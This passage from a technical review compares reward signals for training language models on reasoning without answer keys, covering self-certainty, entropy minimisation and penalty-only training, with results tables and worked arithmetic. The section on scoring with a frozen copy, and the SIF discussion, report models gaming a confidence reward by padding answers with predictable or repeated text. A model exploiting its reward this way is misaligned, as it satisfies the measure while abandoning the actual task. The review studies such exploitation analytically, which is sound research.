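| Self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correctness | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

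On MATH-500, the gain ratio for self-certainty was 94% for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one. The smaller model's ratio is high partly because the untrained model often answered the chat-style prompt with repetitive nonsense. For the larger model, the results of the two rewards differ by 12 problems, which could be due to chance.

The 3B model made its whole gain in the first 10 of the 58 training steps, reaching 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores. The correctness run was behind at that point, with 59.6% and 75.8%, but continued to improve. Zhao and colleagues present the early lead as an advantage of self-certainty. One would also expect this lead if the reward quickly fixed something simple, such as how the model presents its answers, and then improved little else.

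The 3B model's performance fell severely when it was trained with random rewards in the same setup, so not just any reward would have produced Intuitor's gain. The paper does not include a format-reward control, which would have tested the simpler explanation better.

The original recipe failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Even before training, this model tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 then rose from 63.6% to 75.0% with either self-certainty or correctness as the reward. The accuracy of a 14B model rose from 67.4% to 77.0% with self-certainty and to 75.8% with correctness. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which lost accuracy under the format reward of Shao and colleagues, gained 7.0 points with self-certainty and 7.2 with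 correctness.

### The claimed transfer to code

Training the 3B model only on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward raised its LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training it with correctness rewards did not improve the score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty generalizes better because it covers the whole response, not just the final answer. The model trained with self-certainty also tended to explain its approach before writing a program.

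This result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Across four penalty strengths, the self-certainty runs scored 8.1%, 9.0%, 15.3% and 13.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the comparison with the correctness reward uses the highest score. The same four runs scored between 59.8% and 61.8% on MATH-500. The LiveCodeBench advantage disappeared with the larger models, where self-certainty scored 19.0% against 20.0% for correctness on the 7B model, and 30.0% against 29.6% on the 14B model. Self-certainty kept a lead of about four points on CRUXEval-O.

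Some of the 3B model's gain came from attempting the problems at all. On one sample problem, the untrained model and the checkpoints at steps 10 and 20 returned only the placeholder comment from the prompt. The checkpoint at step 30 wrote an incorrect program, and the one at step 40 wrote a correct one. The correctness-trained model also returned the placeholder on one problem and refused to help with another.

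### Scoring with a frozen copy

Intuitor measures self-certainty with the current model, which changes during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring responses with a frozen copy of the untrained model. Around step 100 of that run, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem after its answer. Its responses suddenly grew longer and its accuracy collapsed.

The extra text raised the reward because self-certainty is an average. If a 400-token solution averages 20 and the model adds 400 tokens of easy text that average 26, the score of the whole response rises to 23.

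Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. But the protection can't be complete, since the 7B model had drifted towards adding unrelated problems even with an updated scorer.

Freezing had the opposite effect on majority voting, and training was more stable when the labels came from the untrained model. With frozen labels, the model must still give a particular answer to each problem to earn the reward, whereas a frozen scorer rewards any text that is predictable under the untrained model.

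### Early gains and later losses

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards on more models, also using the MATH training problems. The table shows MATH-500 scores under the self-certainty reward.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
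| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, which Zhang et al. attribute to its extensive mathematical training. The other four models ended well below their starting scores. He et al. also found a decline under self-certainty, though a slower one than under rewards based on entropy or probability.

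For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues counted right answers whether or not they were in the required format. By step 20, the number of right answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but the total number of right answers had slipped from 291 to 289. The early gain was therefore entirely a matter of format. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261. (They give it as 235, but their own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

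During the same training, the model used words such as "but", "wait" and "check" less often. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps at first, because a model that keeps doubting its work may reach the length limit before it states an answer. Later, the model commits to its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained the blends. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved significantly, while one with 20% improved little or not at all. They attribute this to the lower initial entropy of blends with more instruction-tuned weight, whose next-token probabilities were already more concentrated before training. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow format instructions,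 so these blends may have improved less because they had less format to learn.

The contrast between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper treats Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but the 4B model scored 50% on AIME 2025 before this training, so both had probably already been trained for reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.0 points on MATH-500 with self-certainty rewards, compared with 5.8 with correctness rewards.

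The two groups' results also differ for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 61.2% after 58 steps in Zhao and colleagues' study and 49.6% after 60 in *No Free Lunch*. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate, so the last updates could do little damage. However, they also report a run of two passes in which accuracy stayed near its peak. The prompt may also explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues told the 3B model to stop as soon as it had boxed its answer, and the prompt in *No Free Lunch* did not. Zhao and colleagues describe self-certainty as a weaker signal that is more sensitive to such settings.

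### Selective Internal Feedback

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse collapse in Qwen3-1.7B trained with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on the MATH test problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

They argue that the mean leaves out too much information. The spread of self-certainty within each response increased during training, so a rising mean did not show that the model was becoming more certain throughout the response. They then ranked tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models, each rewarded for the average of only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens produced a fast gain and a large later decline, whereas rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain.

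Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. It ranks each response's tokens from most to least certain and takes the average in ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced evenly down the ranking.
2. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. In a full group of eight, it has to beat six of the other seven.

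SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups in which every reward is the same. Adding a stretch of very predictable text is less useful under this scheme, because a large lead in a few windows counts no more than a small lead in the same windows.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their scores over 12 mathematics and science tests. The Intuitor and correctness columns use each run's best checkpoint, and the SIF column uses each run's last checkpoint.

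| Model | Start | Intuitor | SIF | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF's gain ratio is 52% on the Llama model but 126% and 132% on the two Qwen models. The runs with the correctness reward may have been too short to show the full gain from that reward. In this study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 73.3% on MATH-500 with SIF but only 67.8% with the correctness reward. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with a correctness reward and reached 73.6%.

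The evidence that SIF delays collapse is better. As a control, Lu and colleagues rewarded the two responses with the highest mean self-certainty in each group of eight. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%, so switching to a reward of 0 or 1 was not enough to prevent collapse.

A separate run without the windows lasted 40 steps, too few to show the difference they make. The average over five tests fell only from 47.2% to 46.8%. Removing the windows leaves a rule that rewards the top two of eight responses by mean self-certainty, the same rule that collapsed in the longer run. SIF did not stop the decline entirely, as accuracy on its training responses fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end.

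### Correctness or predictable text

Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses to MATH-500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and that Intuitor made the difference clearer. However, this comparison mixes responses to different problems, and easy problems tend to produce responses that are both confident and correct. GRPO compares only responses to the same problem, so self-certainty has to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones when difficulty doesn't vary.

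The comparison by Wilson and colleagues is more relevant to training because it used self-certainty to pick the winning answer within each group. The resulting marks were wrong about three times as often as those from a majority vote. Even this comparison makes Intuitor look better than it is, because it gave every response with the winning answer the same mark, whereas Intuitor gives different rewards to two correct solutions if the wording of one is more predictable.

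Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Intuitor on cybersecurity questions in *Less Data Approximates More*. On one set of 500, untrained Qwen2.5-3B was wrong 44% of the time, and its error rate averaged 46% over the fifth of answers with the highest self-certainty, so its confidence did not indicate which questions it had answered correctly. Intuitor still raised its accuracy on this set from 55.6% to 75.2%, close to the 77.0% from correctness training. Much of that gain may have come from something other than a link between confidence and correctness, although this test also compares answers to different questions. In a run with less data, Intuitor finished with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of the methods they tracked.

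Length by itself doesn't raise the score, since self-certainty is an average, but repetition can, because repeated text is easy to predict. Lu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-1.7B had to add up the proper divisors of 284. Before the collapse, it listed 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142 and correctly got 220. Afterwards, it worked out that 2 × 142 = 284 but left 142 off the list, checked the list several times and got 78. The later response was 950 tokens longer and had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier one.

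## Minimising entropy

Entropy is a more widely used measure of uncertainty than self-certainty, and several groups have trained models to lower it without consulting any reference answers. For a next-token distribution p, it is:

H(p) = −(sum over all tokens of p(token) × ln p(token))

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

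### Entropy and self-certainty can disagree

Lowering a distribution's entropy also moves it further from uniform, because KL(p ‖ U) = ln V − H(p). Self-certainty uses the reverse divergence, KL(U ‖ p), which weights all tokens equally rather than by their probability.

| Probabilities of four words | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.199, 0.001 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

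A reward for low entropy is higher for the top distribution, where one word is clearly the most likely. A reward for self-certainty is higher for the bottom one, even though two words are tied for most likely, because the fourth word has almost no probability.

### Scoring a whole response

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, define two entropy rewards for a complete response:

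trajectory-level reward = sum over positions of ln p(token chosen)

token-level reward = −(sum over positions of H(p))

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four possible next words. Choosing the most likely word adds −0.36 to the trajectory-level reward, and choosing any other adds −2.30. The average is −0.94, which is what the token-level reward adds whichever word the model chooses. The two rewards therefore estimate the same total entropy, but the trajectory-level reward favors responses made of likely words, while the token-level reward favors responses that pass through low-entropy positions.

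Both rewards are sums of terms that are never positive, so adding text to a response can't raise them, and they favor short responses. Padding a response with predictable text can, however, raise an average, as it did with self-certainty.

### Three ways to lower entropy

Agarwal and colleagues tried three methods:

- **EM-FT** samples a response to each prompt and fine-tunes the model to have lower entropy at every position in it.
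- **EM-RL** uses one of the two entropy rewards in reinforcement learning, with four responses to each prompt.
- **EM-INF** involves no training. At each position it adjusts the model's token scores by 5 to 15 small steps to reduce entropy, stopping at a floor, and then samples a token.

EM-FT lowers the entropy of the model's predictions at positions it already reaches, while the token-level reward makes the model more likely to reach positions where entropy is already low. The trajectory-level reward does both. Its average update is the sum of the other two methods' updates, apart from scaling and the penalty for diverging from the original model.

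They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and a fine-tuned version of it on 25,000 programming prompts. The AIME column covers 90 problems from 2022 to 2024.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | Average of five mathematics tests | Average of two coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Correctness reward, RLOO | 73.0 | 23.3 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Correctness reward, GRPO | 71.8 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
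| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, trajectory-level | 67.2 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token-level | 70.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 | 27.0 |

The RLOO run is the closest control for EM-RL because both calculate advantages in the same way. Against that run, the token-level reward has a gain ratio of 95% in mathematics and 90% in programming. EM-FT has a ratio of 81% in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but it barely improved the coding average. On AIME, the RLOO run solved seven more problems than the untrained model, the token-level run solved three more, and EM-FT solved one fewer.

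Agarwal and colleagues used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop each run, so their method still needed some labelled problems. EM-FT stopped after 40 steps and the reinforcement learning runs after 100, which may have been too early to show the correctness reward's full effect. They also didn't run a format-reward control. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a format reward alone raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 22 points at step 150.

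*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) later compared EM-FT with SePT, another way of training a model on its own outputs without rewards. SePT had the higher average on both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, although the two methods also sampled responses differently.

EM-INF comes closest to testing whether concentrating the probabilities is enough without any learning. It raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 to 2.2 points on three instruction-tuned models. Lowering the sampling temperature at uncertain positions did better on two of the three. The gains from EM-INF are much smaller than the 18 points from EM-RL, but the comparison is unfair to EM-INF because these models were already sampling at a temperature of 0.1 and had little randomness left to remove.

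The abstract also reports that EM-INF helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct match or beat models such as GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The Qwen model solved seven of the 65 main problems and GPT-4o solved six. On the easier subproblems, however, the Qwen model scored 27.1%, below GPT-4o's 35.4%.

Agarwal and colleagues state that entropy minimization depends on the model already being capable and on its confidence tracking correctness. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correctness reward raised the five-test average by 6.1 points, while the entropy methods raised it by 0.3 to 0.9 and lowered the score on Minerva Math. They attribute this to Llama's weaker initial reasoning. But their Llama model was instruction-tuned and their Qwen model was not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of earlier training.

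Minimising entropy also had no benefit when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to predict a survey respondent's values from 52 statements about that person. Accuracy was 65.9% before training and 66.0% to 66.3% afterwards. A model can become more confident about what people in general believe without learning anything about a particular person.

### RENT and its format control

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a format control in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, uses GRPO with a reward equal to minus the average entropy per token. They trained six instruction-tuned models separately for each of five tests. For GSM8K they used its separate training problems. For the other tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, they trained on the test questions without the answers.

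Each cell below gives the score before training, after training with a format reward, and after training with RENT.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 38.1 / 39.3 / 49.2 | 14.7 / 15.0 / 16.8 | 4.9 / 5.1 / 6.8 | 0.2 / 1.5 / 3.3 | 17.9 / 24.0 / 26.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.7 / 86.6 / 85.9 | 49.6 / 53.3 / 54.8 | 22.1 / 26.5 / 33.9 | 6.1 / 8.6 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 28.2 / 33.2 |
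| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 74.5 / 75.4 / 74.8 | 54.8 / 55.8 / 59.7 | 25.1 / 25.9 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 5.4 / 7.2 | 24.7 / 27.1 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.2 / 85.7 / 86.3 | 74.4 / 75.6 / 81.0 | 45.2 / 49.0 / 50.4 | 9.2 / 11.7 / 14.5 | 24.4 / 27.6 / 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.6 / 91.3 / 91.1 | 76.2 / 77.4 / 82.3 | 42.3 / 45.8 / 51.8 | 11.0 / 15.6 / 27.0 | 31.1 / 33.8 / 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.6 / 95.7 / 96.7 | 83.4 / 87.3 / 88.2 | 49.5 / 56.0 / 59.1 | 14.3 / 15.4 / 16.7 | 22.5 / 34.0 / 40.0 |

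RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 comparisons and never trailed it by as much as a point. On average across the table, the format reward gained 2.8 points and RENT gained 5.7, so rewarding format alone produced about half as much gain as RENT.

RENT's margin over the format reward is largest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME (11.4 points), Mistral on GSM8K (9.9) and Llama on AMC (7.4). On GSM8K it is negligible for every model except Mistral, though most of these models had little room to improve. Only GSM8K used different questions for training and testing. On the other four tests, some of RENT's margin may come from the model settling on answers to questions it had trained on.

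Five of the six models started below 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing among four options. They must often have failed to give a readable answer or chosen badly in some systematic way, so a gain of a few points doesn't necessarily mean they got better at science.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with a majority-vote reward, Intuitor and random rewards. Averaged over the five tests, RENT scored 57.7, the majority vote 55.9, Intuitor 55.5 and random rewards 52.8. Without AIME, the majority-vote run would have been slightly ahead of RENT. The random-reward run scored within half a point of the format run on every test, so their small gains over the untrained model may have come from something the two runs shared rather than from learning the format.

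The study includes no correctness-reward run, so it provides no gain ratio. Correct answers were much more strongly associated with low entropy in the last part of a response than in the first. But low entropy in the tokens of the final answer was a poor predictor of correctness, perhaps because the reasoning has already determined the answer by then, whether right or wrong.

### One problem and ten steps

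Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, reduced the training to one prompt and ten steps. Their method resembles EM-FT but minimises the average entropy per token. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH-500, and from 29.2% to 51.1% on average over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming.

The method doesn't use reference answers during training, but Gao and colleagues used them to choose the prompt, looking for problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Their example asks for a wind speed and gives the answer as 12.8, which is slightly wrong (the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7).

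The 78.8% is also a favorable result from a procedure whose results vary widely. Across 16 runs that differed only in random seed, the average score on four mathematics tests varied by as much as a factor of two. Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 for their reported results because scores varied more at that temperature and reached higher peaks. Performance peaked around step 10 and then declined, even as entropy kept falling.

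| Starting model | MATH-500 before | After | Six-test average before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 | 78.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 67.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 42.6 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (already trained by reinforcement learning) | 76.8 | 73.0 | 49.3 | 44.5 |

Gao and colleagues say that one-shot entropy minimisation shapes the model's distribution more than it teaches the model anything. The ICML 2026 version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, keeps that description. It reports substantial gains with a 7B model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data to rule out leaked test problems.

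### When lower entropy doesn't help

Chen and colleagues conclude that reducing entropy is not enough to improve a model. Their evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, where entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so a gain didn't require a fall in entropy.

Falling entropy was also not sufficient to improve accuracy. When the model trained on harder problems from past AIME contests instead of the DeepScaleR problems, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without improving much. In some of these runs, accuracy fell along with entropy. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved early in training on the same AIME problems.

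These experiments never reward low entropy directly. A reward assigned by coin flip is as likely to go to a hesitant response as to a confident one, whereas an entropy reward favours confident responses. Chen and colleagues therefore refute the claim that any fall in entropy improves accuracy, but they do not show that an entropy reward carries no useful information. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that an entropy reward works when confidence and correctness are correlated.

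Whether minimising entropy improves accuracy depends on the model and the problem. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. As with majority voting, training will usually move it towards A. If A is right, accuracy on that problem can rise from 70% to 100%, and if B is right, it can fall from 30% to zero. On easy problems, a strong model's most common answer is right much more often than it is wrong. This would explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B did well on MATH-500 but struggled when trained on AIME problems, where its most common answer is more often wrong.

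Training length explains some of the remaining disagreement. The large gains came from runs of 10, 40 or 100 steps. Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop by checking accuracy, and Gao and colleagues stopped near the peak. Longer runs can make the model overconfident and, as with self-certainty, repetitive.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues blamed the poor results of instruction-tuned models on low starting entropy. That may matter here too, and the last two rows of Gao's table fit this explanation. But RENT improved instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which got slightly worse in Gao's experiment. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high as Prabhudesai and colleagues, who mostly trained on the test questions, so starting confidence is only one of several differences.

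Minimising token entropy also penalises harmless variety, such as two wordings of the same correct solution. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* introduced EMPO, which avoids this by minimising entropy over the meanings of answers. In that paper's experiments, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%.

### Entropy under a correctness reward

Correctness training usually lowers entropy as well. Chen and colleagues give an approximation, due to Cui and colleagues (2025), for a single update without clipping:

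change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log probability of a response, its advantage)

When the likely responses are also the rewarded ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example with two answers, entropy starts at 0.61. If A is right, a correctness reward might raise A to 90%, lowering entropy to 0.33. If B is right, entropy first rises to 0.69, when the answers are equally common, and then falls as B becomes more common than A. Entropy may be low at the end of training whichever answer is right, but a correctness reward can lead the model to B, while minimising entropy can't.

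Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve R = −a × exp(H) + b to many training runs. Performance R rises as entropy H falls, and levels off as entropy approaches zero. A correctness reward that successfully favors right answers will usually both lower entropy and improve performance, so the curve doesn't show that falling entropy caused the improvement.

If entropy minimization matches the gain from a correctness reward, then a gain of that size was therefore possible just by making the model's likeliest outputs more probable. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the token-level reward came within one point of the RLOO run's five-test average, so that run is poor evidence that the correctness reward taught the model new reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the entropy methods account for at most one of the six points gained with the correctness reward.

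Even on Qwen, the fall in entropy may not have caused the improvement in score. *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, by Tianle Wang, investigates a result from the single-problem study by Wang, Yang and colleagues, in which a training term that *raises* entropy, with no reward for the outcome, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4 points on MATH-500. The format reward in that study improved the same model by 29 points. If raising and lowering entropy can both produce a gain of this size, both may be correcting the same fault, such as endless repetition, before they have much effect on reasoning.

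Whether training raises or lowers entropy does matter if it continues. Agarwal and colleagues note that training only to raise entropy eventually collapses. In *ETR* (2026), which uses entropy to shorten reasoning, maximizing entropy produced maximum-length responses with almost no correct answers. Rewarding a fall in entropy over the course of a response kept the reasoning short, but accuracy dropped substantially without the correctness reward.

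Gao and colleagues found further signs that correctness training has a different effect from entropy minimisation. Their entropy-minimised models did worse as the sampling temperature rose, while models trained with correctness rewards often did better. When they applied entropy minimisation after correctness training, accuracy steadily declined, but correctness training after entropy minimisation brought further gains. Some of those gains could come from repairing overconfidence, but the gains also suggest that the correctness reward supplied information that the model's own confidence had not.

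## Training only on correct or only on incorrect responses

Other experiments still use the answer key to grade responses, but train on only the correct or only the incorrect ones. Positive-only training makes correct responses more likely, and negative-only training makes incorrect responses less likely.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training a Qwen model only on incorrect responses improved its mathematics almost as much as training on both correct and incorrect ones, even though negative-only training never directly reinforces a correct solution.

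### Splitting the reward

Zhu and colleagues gave +1 to a correct response and −1 to an incorrect one, so the average reward on a problem is:

average reward = probability of a correct response − probability of an incorrect response

Positive-only training raises the first term, and negative-only training lowers the second.

GRPO's advantages would all be zero if only correct or only incorrect responses were left, so Zhu and colleagues used the raw rewards. If three of eight responses are correct, positive-only training raises the probability of those three with a weight of 1 each, and negative-only training lowers the probability of the other five with the same weight. A group of eight incorrect responses has no effect under GRPO but produces eight penalties under negative-only training.

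They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 1,024 problems per step and eight responses to each. For comparison, they trained the same models with PPO and GRPO on all the responses. They also tried Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the full penalty for an incorrect response but reduces the reward for a correct one to +0.1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, based on 256 attempts at each problem.

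| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@8 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC pass@1 | AMC pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
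| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On single attempts, negative-only training achieved 95% of GRPO's gain on MATH, 93% on AIME 2025 and 96% on AMC. Positive-only training achieved 83% of GRPO's gain on MATH and scored slightly higher than GRPO on AIME 2025 and AMC.

These ratios mean something different from a format reward's ratio because both halves of the experiment use an answer key to grade responses. The 95% is the share of the gain that penalties alone can produce, and it doesn't show how much a model can gain without a key.

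Zhu and colleagues' results don't show that penalizing incorrect responses taught the model which mathematics was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves with almost any reward, and a response that rambles without reaching an answer counts as incorrect, so negative-only training also discourages rambling. They did not run a control that penalized responses at random or only for lacking a readable answer.

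Training only on correct responses and training only on incorrect ones differ more in their results when the model has many attempts. On MATH, the positive-only model was behind the untrained one at four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%) and 5.7 points behind at 256. The gap at 256 attempts is about 285 of the 5,000 test problems, which is far too many to be chance.

The results for 256 attempts on the smaller tests deserve less weight. Weighted-REINFORCE's ten-point lead over the untrained model on AIME is a difference of three problems. Lucky guesses can also raise the score, especially for a model with more varied output. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

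Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, turned off. Negative-only training raised its single-attempt MATH score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Positive-only training did not improve the score. Because the model already had the ability before this training, these gains are evidence that penalties can bring out an existing ability, but not that they can create one.

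### What one update does to one token

Before choosing each token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit, z, and the model turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

To reward a token, the training moves the logits in the direction that raises ln p of that token fastest. Differentiating ln p gives the size of each change, up to a common step size:

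change in the rewarded token's logit = 1 − p(rewarded token)

change in any other token's logit = −p(that other token)

A penalty reverses both signs. (Zhu and colleagues' printed formulas have an extra factor of p for the chosen token, because they differentiate the probability itself. The loss they trained with uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the extra factor cancels at the start of an update.)

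Suppose the model can choose between three words, A, B and C, and the training takes a step of size 1 on A.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Logit change if A is rewarded | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | |
| Probability afterwards | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Logit change if A is penalized | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | |
| Probability afterwards | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.08 |

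Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. When the training rewards A, the products are 0.824, 0.222 and 0.164, which sum to 1.210, so A's new probability is 0.824/1.210, or 0.68.

The reward lowers the probability of both alternatives, even if one of them would also have led to a correct answer. The penalty raises both, and raises B more because B was already more likely. A word that started at a probability of 0.0001 would stay at about 0.0001. Penalties therefore move probability towards alternatives that were already plausible.

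An entropy bonus, a common way to keep output varied, doesn't preserve the model's preferences this way. With the same three words and step size, it would raise the logit of C, the less likely word, by 0.12 and B's by only 0.05.

The factor 1 − p also limits how much the penalty harms the model's ordinary use of language. A wrong solution still contains many correct English words, and if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, the penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01.

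A penalty can also reduce variety. If training penalizes C instead of A, the probabilities become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.84. Most of the probability that C loses goes to A, which was already the most likely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observed the same pattern in training. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to likely tokens and lowered it when applied to unlikely ones. Stronger rewards had the opposite effects.

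### Why the two halves lead to different models

With unlimited samples, training only on correct responses and training only on incorrect ones would push the model in exactly the same direction. Suppose A is correct, B and C are wrong, and the model writes A half the time. Rewarding A then changes the three logits by an average of +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, and penalizing B and C whenever the model writes them gives the same averages. They match because the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect response sum to one, so raising the first lowers the second by the same amount.

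The difference comes from training on a few responses at a time. If a problem has two good solutions and the sample contains only one of them, positive-only training makes that one more likely and the other less likely, so the next sample is more likely to contain the same solution again. This can continue even on problems that the model always solves. Negative-only training makes no updates on a problem once the model stops getting it wrong.

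Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On test problems, entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was in between.

A narrower model can score higher with one attempt per problem but lower with many. On a two-problem test, a model might solve one problem on 50% of attempts and the other on 5%. Its pass@1 is then 27.5%, and its pass@64 is 98% because 64 attempts will almost always include a success on the harder problem. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@64 falls to 53%.

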